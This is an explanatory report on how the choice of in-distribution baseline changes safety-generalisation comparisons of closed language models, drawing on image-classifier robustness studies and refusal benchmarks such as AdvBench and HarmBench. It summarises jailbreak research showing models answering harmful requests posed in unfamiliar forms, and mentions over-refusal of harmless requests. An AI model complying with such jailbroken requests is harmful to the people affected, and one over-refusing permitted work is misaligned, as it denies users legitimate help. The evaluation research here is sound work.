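# Choosing the in-distribution baseline when comparing models trained on undisclosed data

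## What an in-distribution baseline is and why closed models lack one

Developers train large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. Evaluators then check how far that training carries over to requests unlike those in the training data. In-distribution (ID) prompts come from the same kind of data as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts come from a different kind. Evaluators often summarise how well the training carries over with the generalisation gap, which is the model's ID score minus its OOD score. The ID score is the baseline from which they measure the drop.

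To choose a baseline, an evaluator needs to know what the training data look like. Only the developer knows this for a closed model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training data are not public. Outsiders therefore use a substitute, called a proxy baseline, such as a refusal benchmark (a fixed set of harmful requests for testing whether models decline) or a preference dataset (prompts with two answers each, labelled to show which is better or safer). Two evaluators who choose different proxies can disagree about which model generalises better, even if they test the same models on the same unfamiliar prompts.

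### Safety training and unfamiliar prompts

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining. Safety training comes later and usually combines several kinds of data. The developer may train the model to imitate written refusals of harmful requests. It may also collect preference data and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeller would choose. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model or another AI grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes human preferences and AI feedback as the typical ingredients of safety training. Developers also use red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and train against the weaknesses they find.

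Safety training uses a finite set of prompts, and a model may or may not refuse a harmful request that looks nothing like them. Wei and colleagues call it "mismatched generalization" when the model does not refuse. Pretraining covers more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model can understand and carry out requests in forms that safety training did not cover. When a harmful request comes in one of these forms, the model answers it competently instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues also doubted that larger models would fix this, because a larger model may pick up abilities from pretraining faster than the developer extends the safety data to cover them.

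They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all released or announced in early 2023. Attacks that exploited this mismatch, or a second weakness in which following instructions conflicts with safety, succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they evaluated. The models are long out of date, but the reasoning still applies because it depends on safety data being narrower than pretraining data. The mismatch matters in practice because a harmful request stays harmful in any form and the person making it chooses the form, so a test that uses only familiar prompts will overstate how safe a model is in use.

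Wei and colleagues' choice of harmful prompts illustrates the baseline problem. They took 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming work, reasoning that such examples had informed the safety training. They also had GPT-4 generate prompts and kept 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer. Both sets are proxies for the real training prompts. The researchers could not check whether the training data contained similar prompts, or whether it lacked the unusual forms on which the models failed. Their explanation of the failures depends on their judgement that it probably lacked those forms.

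### How the gap orders models

Most safety comparisons score a model by its safe rate, the share of harmful prompts that it refuses or answers safely. With safe rates in percentage points, the generalisation gap is

G = ID − OOD

and evaluators read a smaller G as better generalisation. For two models A and B, A has the smaller gap when

ID_A − OOD_A < ID_B − OOD_B

and moving terms across gives

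ID_A − ID_B < OOD_A − OOD_B.

A has a smaller gap than B exactly when A's lead over B on the baseline is smaller than its lead on the OOD test, counting a deficit as a negative lead. If a new baseline lowers every model's ID score by ten points, every gap shrinks by ten points and the models' ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the new baseline changes some models' scores more than others'.

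Two hypothetical models, A and B, have safe rates of 80 and 85 on the OOD test. An evaluator then tries two proxy baselines.

| | OOD test | Baseline 1 | Gap with baseline 1 | Baseline 2 | Gap with baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 95 | 15 | 84 | 4 |
| Model B | 85 | 97 | 12 | 96 | 11 |

With baseline 1, B has the smaller gap and leads, but with baseline 2, A leads by 7 points, even though the models and the OOD test are the same. A trails B by 5 points on the OOD test, by 2 on baseline 1 and by 12 on baseline 2. The order flips because 5 lies between 2 and 12. In general, swapping one baseline for another reverses the order of two models exactly when their OOD difference falls between their two baseline differences. Models with similar OOD scores are therefore the easiest to reorder.

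For more than two models, Kendall's tau measures how closely the rankings under two baselines agree. It is the number of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, tau runs from 1 for identical rankings, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for a complete reversal. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if a change of baseline reverses nine of them, tau is (36 − 9)/45, or 0.6.

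If every model has the same near-perfect baseline score, say 99, the baseline adds nothing to the comparison. Each gap is 99 minus the OOD score, so ranking models by smallest gap gives the same order as ranking them by highest OOD score. Evaluators call a test saturated when nearly all models score close to the maximum, and developers' own refusal tests can become saturated. A nearly saturated baseline adds little. If all the ID scores lie within two points of each other, using the gap can reverse the order of two models only when their OOD scores are less than two points apart. The 317 prompts in *Jailbroken* are an extreme case, because the filter kept only prompts that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had initially refused.

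The opposite problem arises when baseline scores vary widely and OOD scores do not. Ranking models by gap then nearly reverses their baseline ranking. For example, a model with a safe rate of 60% on the baseline and 58% on the OOD test has a gap of 2 points, while one with 98% and 90% has a gap of 8. The first model appears to generalise better, although it mishandles 42% of unfamiliar requests and the second mishandles 10%. In a narrow sense it does generalise better, because it is almost equally unsafe on both tests. A model that never refuses anything has a gap of zero, and so does one that refuses everything, including harmless requests (over-refusal). Researchers who study image classifiers partly address this problem with effective robustness, the OOD accuracy above what a model's ID accuracy predicts.

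A proxy brings in an error of its own. Write P for a model's score on the proxy and ID for the score it would get on prompts from its real training distribution. The gap that an outsider can measure is

P − OOD = (ID − OOD) + (P − ID).

The first bracket is the gap the evaluator wants, and the second is the error of the proxy. If the error were the same size for every model, the ranking would still be correct, even if all the published gaps were wrong. There is little reason to expect equal errors, because each developer has its own safety data. A public benchmark may be much more similar to one developer's training prompts than to another's. The model whose training prompts are less similar to the benchmark will tend to score lower on it, which alone will make its gap look smaller. Two models with different training data may not even have an ID set in common.

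### Three meanings of "training-like"

Evaluators can mean different things when they describe a prompt set as close to a model's training data. Suppose a developer's safety data include a short English question about how to forge a signature on a cheque.

A prompt can match a training prompt in topic, in wording and format, or in source. If the training prompt is a short, direct English question about cheque forgery, a request for a long story in which a character explains cheque forgery matches it only in topic. A short, direct English question about tampering with an electricity meter has the same wording and format but a different topic. Two prompts share a source if, for instance, the same contractors wrote both under the same instructions, or the developer split one dataset at random and kept part of it out of training. Only a match in source corresponds to what statisticians mean by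 in-distribution. Prompts from one source usually resemble each other in topic and wording as well, but such a resemblance does not show that two prompts share a source.

If the baseline and the OOD test cover the same harms and differ only in phrasing, the gap between their safe rates measures how well refusals carry over to new phrasing. If the OOD test also adds new harms, a fall in the safe rate could come from either change, or from requests that are harder to judge, which would lower the score even of a model trained on similar ones.

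Of the three kinds of match, topic is the easiest for outsiders to judge, because many companies publish the list of risks they considered. Nine of the 13 companies in Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, do so, and an evaluator can build a prompt set around such a list. Outsiders mostly have to guess at wording and format. To confirm a match in source, they need either the training data or a developer willing to say where a prompt set came from.

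Even the developer might find it hard to say which training data count as safety data. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that its alignment improvements ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. A file of refusal examples would be only part of what shaped such a model's behaviour on harmful prompts.

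### What developers disclose about safety data

As of late 2026, the main transparency index and two disclosure laws address training data, but none requires developers to reveal the prompts used in safety training or to describe them in enough detail for an outsider to write similar ones.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the index every year. In the third and latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 indicators and found an average of about 41, down from 58 the year before. Training data were among the weakest areas. Companies earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired their data, but only 15% for data properties, which cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders can access the data, and whether they could replicate them. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5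 all scored zero on data properties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which release their models' weights, did only a little better, disclosing the size of their training data but none of the other four properties.

The indicators closest to safety training are about mitigations, the measures a company applies after pretraining to reduce risks. Eight of the 13 companies listed their mitigations, five linked them to particular risks, and three published evaluations of whether they worked. A company can earn these points without releasing any training prompts. Other indicators cover the largest sources of human-written and synthetic data and the instructions given to data workers, which could include some safety data, but no indicator specifically covers safety prompts. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests of its model's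 capabilities, so an evaluator will rarely find a published answer on whether a well-known benchmark was used in training.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a common template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this to every stage of training, explicitly including alignment and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected dataset). The template has a place for synthetic data from AI feedback and another for human-labelled data and human data from reinforcement learning. Safety prompts are therefore in scope. But providers need not disclose the specific data or the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of text only by ticking one of three ranges, the highest of which is above 10 trillion tokens (word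 fragments). The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, while protecting trade secrets. A general description is enough for that purpose, but it is of little use for building a baseline.

The filings confirm this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists safety, alongside coding and reasoning, as a purpose for which specialised models "may be used to generate examples". It gives no number, topic or sample. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), the entry on types of text mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" without further detail. Under other sources, where the template puts human-labelled data and human data from reinforcement learning, Anthropic mentions only physical texts that it acquired. An outsider learns from these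 two documents that OpenAI may generate synthetic safety examples and that Anthropic uses preference data, which anyone familiar with the field would have assumed.

Compliance has at least grown. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. The obligation has applied to new models since August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027, but the EU could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. By early December 2026, the tracker that grew out of this work, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack a required one. The lab grades summaries from A+ to F, and gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The usefulness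 grades reflect whether people can act on the information to protect their rights, and an evaluator looking for safety prompts would probably give lower ones.

California's AB 2013 also covers post-training data, because it defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning (State of California, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*). The disclosure it requires is similarly limited. Since January 2026, developers have had to post documentation that includes a "high-level summary" of their datasets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without detailing individual datasets.

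OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their European filings that they may train on users' conversations, subject to privacy settings and terms of service, which further complicates the choice of a proxy. Evaluators' test prompts can enter the training data this way. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed 212 papers that had run GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and found that 90 of them had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed training on what users typed. Those 90 papers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. Exposure does not prove that OpenAI trained on the samples, and the same policy excluded data sent through its API. Still, a public prompt set that resembled no company's safety data when it was released may be in one company's training data a year later but not in another's, and evaluators cannot tell which from the published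 documents.

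## Image classifiers: ImageNet or YFCC as the baseline

Outsiders can often compare the baseline for an image classifier with its real training data, which they cannot do for a closed language model, because many image classifiers were trained on public datasets and researchers trained some of the models themselves. Researchers have also tested the effect of the baseline directly by comparing two groups of models, each trained on its own dataset. Changing the baseline reversed which group appeared more robust.

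ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and a separate test set. For a model trained on ImageNet, this test set is strictly in-distribution because its images come from the same source as the training images. Several OOD tests use the same classes. ImageNet-V2 is a newer re-creation of the test set, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. The score is accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly.

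### Predicting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use two hypothetical models to show why comparing models is difficult. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the OOD test, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. B has the higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points between the tests and A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust. To measure how much more, they asked what OOD accuracy to expect from a model with a given ID accuracy.

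They answered this with 78 standard models, trained only on ImageNet and without any special technique for robustness. When they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, the models fell close to a straight line, provided that both axes used the logit scale:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

This scale stretches the two ends of the range, so an improvement from 95% to 96% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The fit was nearly perfect for ImageNet-V2, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 1.00 after rounding, and 0.95 for ObjectNet. The line turns an ID accuracy x into a predicted OOD accuracy:

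β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here w is the slope, b is the intercept, and expit reverses the logit. Effective robustness is the surplus over the prediction:

ρ = OOD − β(ID)

Suppose w = 1 and b = −0.6. Model A's ID accuracy of 0.80 has a logit of 1.386. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.786, and applying expit gives a predicted accuracy of 68.7%. A actually scores 75%, so its effective robustness is +6.3 points. The same steps give B a predicted accuracy of 83.2% and an effective robustness of −7.2 points. The line predicts a drop of 11.3 points for A but only 6.8 for B, so the simple gap would make an ordinary 80% model look less robust than an ordinary 90% one.

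Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 204 models. Most techniques for improving robustness helped little on OOD tests made of unmodified images. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, though the gains were uneven. On ImageNet-V2, several models trained on a billion Instagram photographs had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google dataset had −0.23. On ImageNet-R, models with extra training data reached as high as 29.1 points. Taori and colleagues cautioned that the extra data might contain renditions, which would make ImageNet-R less OOD for these models. They had asked the researchers behind the Instagram models for more information about the dataset but did not yet have enough to estimate how many renditions it contained.

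### CLIP's lead with ImageNet as the baseline

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their accompanying text from the web. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it can be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, whereas *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports a loss of about 6 for CLIP models.

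Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its content, language used in training, language used at test time, and CLIP's training objective. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs that came from Flickr, then trained CLIP-style models and ordinary classifiers on the same images. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, so the captions added no effective robustness.

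Fang and colleagues also used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They trained a model on the images alone, then taught it ImageNet's classes by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same dataset. The two models had similar effective robustness. Changes to the test phrases and the training objective did not explain CLIP's advantage either, and earlier work had ruled out the size of the training set. Fang and colleagues concluded that the content of the training data was responsible.

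Throughout this work, the ID score was measured on ImageNet, which was a true ID set for the ImageNet models but only a proxy for CLIP and the YFCC models. The results therefore have two possible explanations. Models trained on varied web images may learn something that carries over better to new tests, or they may look more robust because the baseline does not match their data. Experiments that change the training data but keep ImageNet as the baseline cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each change also alters how well ImageNet matches the training set.

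### The same models with a YFCC baseline

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared the same models under different in-distribution baselines in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the out-of-distribution test.

YFCC has no class labels, so its test set was built by searching each image's tags for ImageNet class names. An image was kept only if its tags pointed to a single class. The test set contains 50 images from every class with at least 100 such images, for a total of 22,550 images in 451 classes, all held out of training. All models were scored only on classes that appear in every test set involved.

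With ImageNet as the ID set, the line through the YFCC models lay above the line through the ImageNet models except at very low accuracies, so the YFCC models appeared more robust, as in Fang and colleagues' study. With the YFCC test set as the baseline, most of the ImageNet line lay above the YFCC line, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust. Shi and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes. In each case, the models trained on a different dataset from the baseline appeared more robust.

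As with the simple gap, a mismatched baseline tends to lower a model's ID score. Here that also lowers the predicted OOD score, which makes the actual one look better. For example, a hypothetical YFCC model might score 80% on the YFCC test set, 70% on ImageNet and 68.7% on the OOD test. If the illustrative line from above applies to both baselines, the predicted OOD score is 68.7% with the YFCC baseline, so the model has no effective robustness. With the ImageNet baseline, the prediction is about 56.2%, so the same model has 12.5 points of effective robustness. Switching from YFCC to ImageNet also shrinks the simple gap from 11.3 points to 1.3.

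### Two baselines and a plane

Shi and colleagues' solution was to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once. If x is a model's accuracy on one ID set and y its accuracy on the other, the prediction is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

and effective robustness is again the actual OOD accuracy minus the prediction. On the logit scale this equation describes a plane instead of a line. A model that does badly on the unfamiliar ID set no longer gets a low prediction from that score alone, because its accuracy on the familiar set counts too.

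Fitting the plane requires models with many different combinations of the two accuracies. Shi and colleagues produced them by training on random subsets, from 5% to 50% of a dataset, and by mixing datasets. For a mixture, they drew a fraction λ of one dataset and 1 − λ of the other, with λ between 0.01 and 0.5 when they combined ImageNet with web data. They did this for ImageNet and YFCC, and again for ImageNet and 15 million images from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. The fits used 103 models in the first comparison and 107 in the second. The mixtures mattered most for ObjectNet, where leaving them out of the fit in the LAION comparison raised the plane's average error on models trained on mixtures from 1.47 points to 2.91.

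The table gives average effective robustness across ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in percentage points, as Shi and colleagues measured it.

| Comparison | Training data | ImageNet baseline only | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| | Mixture | 3.32 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
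| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| | Mixture | 0.73 | −0.03 |

ImageNet models fall below zero in the third column because Shi and colleagues fitted even the single line to all the models, whereas Taori and colleagues had used only standard ImageNet models. LAION models led ImageNet models by 11 points with one baseline and by 0.02 points with two.

The plane also predicted OOD accuracy much better. For the LAION comparison, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch. Adding a second predictor can never lower R² in a fit of this kind, so small rises, such as from 0.992 to 0.999 on ImageNet-V2, are weak evidence. The rise on ImageNet-R, across 107 models, is far too large to dismiss in this way, and the average error there fell from 9.23 points to 1.32.

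Shi and colleagues also put the plane to a harder test, using models that played no part in the fit. For CLIP models that other researchers had trained on the full LAION-400M dataset, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points with one baseline to 1.30 with two, though the plane still underestimated these models by 7.49 points on ImageNet-R. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their own LAION models on ImageNet, the average error on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 4.78 points with one baseline to 7.50 with two. Models made by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning still had a surplus of 4.68 points across the four tests. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about these averaged models because their training distribution is unclear. Language models that go through pretraining and then several kinds of safety training raise a similar difficulty.

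Adding the second baseline also changed the ranking of individual models trained on the same data. For LAION models, Shi and colleagues compared rankings based on the LAION test set alone with rankings based on both ID sets. Kendall's tau was 0.65 on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but −0.27 on ImageNet-Sketch and −0.49 on ImageNet-V2. For ImageNet models, with ImageNet as the single baseline, tau ranged from 0.31 to 0.97. Some of this reordering probably reflects how similar the models are. On ImageNet-V2, the LAION models' effective robustness has a standard deviation of only 0.57 points with both baselines, so small changes in the prediction can reorder them. When all models share one training set, Shi and colleagues advise using the single-baseline and two-baseline methods together.

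At the same ImageNet accuracy, a LAION model recognises far more sketches than an ImageNet model does, so it is the better choice for classifying sketches. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models nevertheless have no advantage in effective robustness, because the model's accuracy on images like its own training data already accounts for most of this gap. They and Fang and colleagues agree that the benefit comes from the training data, but disagree about whether to call it robustness. That depends on whether the evaluator wants to know how well a model performs on unfamiliar images or how much better it performs than its accuracy on familiar images would suggest.

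### What the two-baseline method requires

Shi and colleagues state that their method "requires fully knowing the training distributions of all the evaluated models" and that it does not directly apply to models with private training data. This excludes the original CLIP, because OpenAI never released its 400 million training pairs. The conclusions about CLIP come from models that others trained in the same way on public data. For closed language models, an evaluator would need a separate in-distribution set for each developer's undisclosed safety data.

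The method also assumes that the ID sets are closer to each other than to the OOD test. This is plausible for ImageNet, YFCC and LAION when the OOD test consists of sketches, because all three datasets consist largely of ordinary photographs. It is less obvious for safety data. One developer might train mainly on short harmful questions and another on long conversations in which an AI agent uses software tools. A test of long conversations would then resemble the second developer's training data but not the first's, so the evaluator could not treat both as a shared ID region.

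Using more baselines also requires more models, because each baseline adds a parameter to the fit. A line has two parameters, a plane has three, and a fit with ten baselines would have eleven. Shi and colleagues used more than 100 models for each pair of datasets, and warned that extending the method to more datasets could be costly. They could create more models by retraining on part of the data or on a mixture of datasets. Someone comparing closed models has only the versions each developer has released, and cannot ask for one trained on half of Anthropic's safety data and half of OpenAI's.

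Even with enough models, the fit works only where OOD accuracy closely follows ID accuracy among models with the same training data. Shi and colleagues note that this relationship fails for some tests and can even reverse, and they suggest using the method only when the fit is good enough.

### Whether the OOD tests were unfamiliar

The last limitation Shi and colleagues raise is that ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are OOD for a model trained on ImageNet, but may not be for one trained on data from the whole web, which may contain many sketches and paintings.

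Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether near-copies explained CLIP's results. They started with about 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training set. For each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, they then removed every training image that resembled it more closely than its nearest match in ImageNet did. This removed 8.3 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.21% without the removal. The line for ImageNet models predicts only about 14% at this model's ImageNet accuracy, so near-copies explained only a small part of CLIP's surplus over that line. Because the training data included ImageNet's own training images, a poor match with the ImageNet baseline is also less likely to explain the whole surplus.

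Removing near-copies of test images leaves other images in the same style. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats may remain in the training data. Many of the same researchers later trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions such as sketches (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They found that at least 7.9% of the LAION images, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. About 11 million renditions remained in a version of the 2023 data from which near-copies of images in six test sets had been removed.

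They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images and another on 57 million random LAION images, and tested both on datasets filtered to remove images of the wrong style. The first model scored 39.7% on natural images and 17.8% on renditions, while the second scored 37.0% and 39.6%. More than half of the second model's accuracy on renditions therefore depended on having renditions, or images with some of their features, in the training data. This comparison uses raw accuracy and training sets of equal size, so it does not depend on the choice of ID baseline.

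The finding supports Shi and colleagues' doubts about CLIP's apparent robustness, and it may also explain why their second baseline worked so well. They drew that baseline's test set from LAION, so it probably contains renditions too. Accuracy on it would then partly measure how well a model recognises drawings, which would help to predict results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two tests where R² improved most. If so, the plane partly corrected for one group of models having already trained on images like those in the OOD tests.

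### Other measures and language models

Some researchers do without a baseline. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 650 image models and decided against fitted lines because the models had many different training sets. Their main measure is average accuracy across several OOD tests. By this measure, an ordinary classifier trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as a CLIP model of the same basic design trained on 400 million. But a model that is simply more accurate everywhere will also look more robust, which is the problem Taori and colleagues set out to fix.

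*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, 2024) still compares pretrained models with a line fitted to models trained from scratch on a single reference dataset.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) applied related methods to language models, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different stages of training. It measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. For each training set-up, plotting loss on general web text against loss on the correct answers to test questions gave a smooth curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model's architecture moved it only slightly and changing its size hardly moved it at all. Two models with the same training data and similar training losses should therefore do about equally well on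 the test questions.

Most of the paper's plots use text from one dataset, FineWeb-Edu, as the baseline for every model, including models trained on other datasets. The paper calls this choice arbitrary and reports that it does not affect the results. Its main result, that different training data produce different curves, can hold under any baseline. But the image models show that changing the baseline can reverse which curve looks better. The experiments measure how well open models predict text, so they do not show whether refusals of harmful requests follow similarly regular curves.

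## AdvBench and HarmBench as stand-ins for safety training data

AdvBench and HarmBench are widely used refusal benchmarks. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) counts over 5,700 papers that cite them or the main prompt sets derived from them. ImageNet's test set has a matching training set, but these benchmarks do not, so an evaluator who uses either as a baseline for closed models is assuming that it resembles safety data that outsiders cannot see.

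### How researchers built and reused the prompts

Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, created AdvBench to test a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Refusal tests use the harmful instructions part of AdvBench, which has 520 instructions in the released version. These are short commands, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb, and Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, describe them as written by a language model. Zou and colleagues noted that most safety-trained models would not comply with such requests if asked directly, which made the requests suitable for testing whether a jailbreak could overturn a refusal.

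Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the 510 requests in *HarmBench* by hand, guided by a GPT-4 summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Of these, 200 are standard requests in the style of AdvBench and a similar competition dataset, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context, and 110 come with an image. One contextual request supplies a profile of a fictional voter and asks for an email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on the contextual requests than on the others. Some researchers, including Golchin and Wetter, use only the standard 200, so two papers that report HarmBench scores may have used different prompts.

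Later benchmarks reused material from AdvBench and HarmBench. Of the 100 requests in *JailbreakBench* (2024), 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition dataset. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which has 440 prompts in 44 categories, started from ten earlier datasets. About 10% of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT (Souly et al.) come from AdvBench, so an evaluator who uses AdvBench as the baseline and StrongREJECT as the OOD test has some of the same prompts in both.

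### The case for treating them as training-like

Developers have had access to both benchmarks for more than two years, and public prompts do end up in training sets. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes safety training on 180 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 220 from HEx-PHI, both refusal benchmarks. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open model, compares public training datasets with the model's own tests and reports finding 6.3% of HarmBench in a dataset of jailbreak examples and 9.4% in a collection of a million chatbot conversations. The style of the benchmark prompts is also plausible for safety training data, since a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests would probably include many short, blunt ones.

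Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning attacks or defences on HarmBench's 410 test requests, or on requests with the same meaning. They cannot enforce the rule, but a developer who follows it will deliberately leave HarmBench out of the safety data.

The remaining argument is that models almost always refuse these prompts, as we would expect if they had trained on them. Golchin and Wetter gave ten models the plain prompts and used GPT-5.1 to judge the answers. They used the 200 standard HarmBench requests and, after removing near-duplicates, 207 from AdvBench. The average safe rate was 96% on AdvBench and 89% on HarmBench. The table shows the safe rates, in per cent, for six of the models.

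| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 89.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7 | 78.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.9 | 86.0 | 3.9 |
| Grok 4 (fast version) | 82.1 | 64.0 | 18.1 |

AdvBench is close to saturated for most of these models, but HarmBench is not. The two benchmarks rank only two pairs of the ten models in opposite orders, yet they would produce quite different generalisation gaps. If Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B had the same score on some OOD test, Llama's gap would be 5.8 points smaller with AdvBench as the baseline, but 7.5 points larger with HarmBench.

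Safe rates also depend on the judge. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran five refusal benchmarks, including JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, on 13 open models and scored all the answers with each benchmark's method. For one prompt set, the share of answers judged unsafe ranged from 12% to 97% depending on the method. Changing the scoring method tended to move the results more than changing the prompts, though they call this comparison suggestive because they tested few models. If a baseline score comes from one paper and an OOD score from another, the gap between them may mostly reflect the difference between two judges.

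### What near-total refusal can mean

Developers may have trained on the AdvBench prompts or on similar prompts of their own, or the prompts may be so plainly harmful that almost any safety training is enough for a model to refuse them. An evaluator needs to know which before using AdvBench as a baseline. A model may score higher on prompts it has trained on than on new prompts from the same source, which would make the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores too large. If the prompts are easy to refuse, the baseline will be saturated whatever the models were trained on.

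Some models are too old to have been trained on AdvBench. Zou and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, four months before their paper introduced the benchmark. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of 388 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%, so a model can evidently refuse more than 90% of AdvBench requests without having been trained on them.

For newer models, this becomes a question of benchmark contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use the term for information about the answers that a model gets other than through the ability under test. In direct contamination, the training data contain the test item, perhaps paraphrased or translated. In distributional contamination, the item is new but training has made its pattern very familiar. Both are faults in an ordinary test, but for a baseline the evaluator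 wants items with a familiar pattern, and it is difficult to show that the pattern is familiar to the model.

The best evidence would come from searching the training data, which only the developer of a closed model can do. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes such a search for a model that screens prompts for attacks. Its developers had filtered the training data against four internal test sets. But when they later compared about 737,000 training texts with the benchmarks on which they reported results, they found overlap with 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt-injection attacks. A search for shared word sequences can still miss paraphrases.

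Outsiders can reword the prompts instead. Angulo and colleagues advise choosing, before any scoring, a set of changes that preserve what the test measures, then reporting results for both the original and altered items. A model that has only memorised refusals to particular prompts should do worse on the reworded ones. A model should do about as well on both versions if it trained on a range of similar prompts or if the prompts are easy. Angulo and colleagues treat a difference larger than chance as evidence of contamination but not proof, and they say the truthful entry for closed models is often "unknown".

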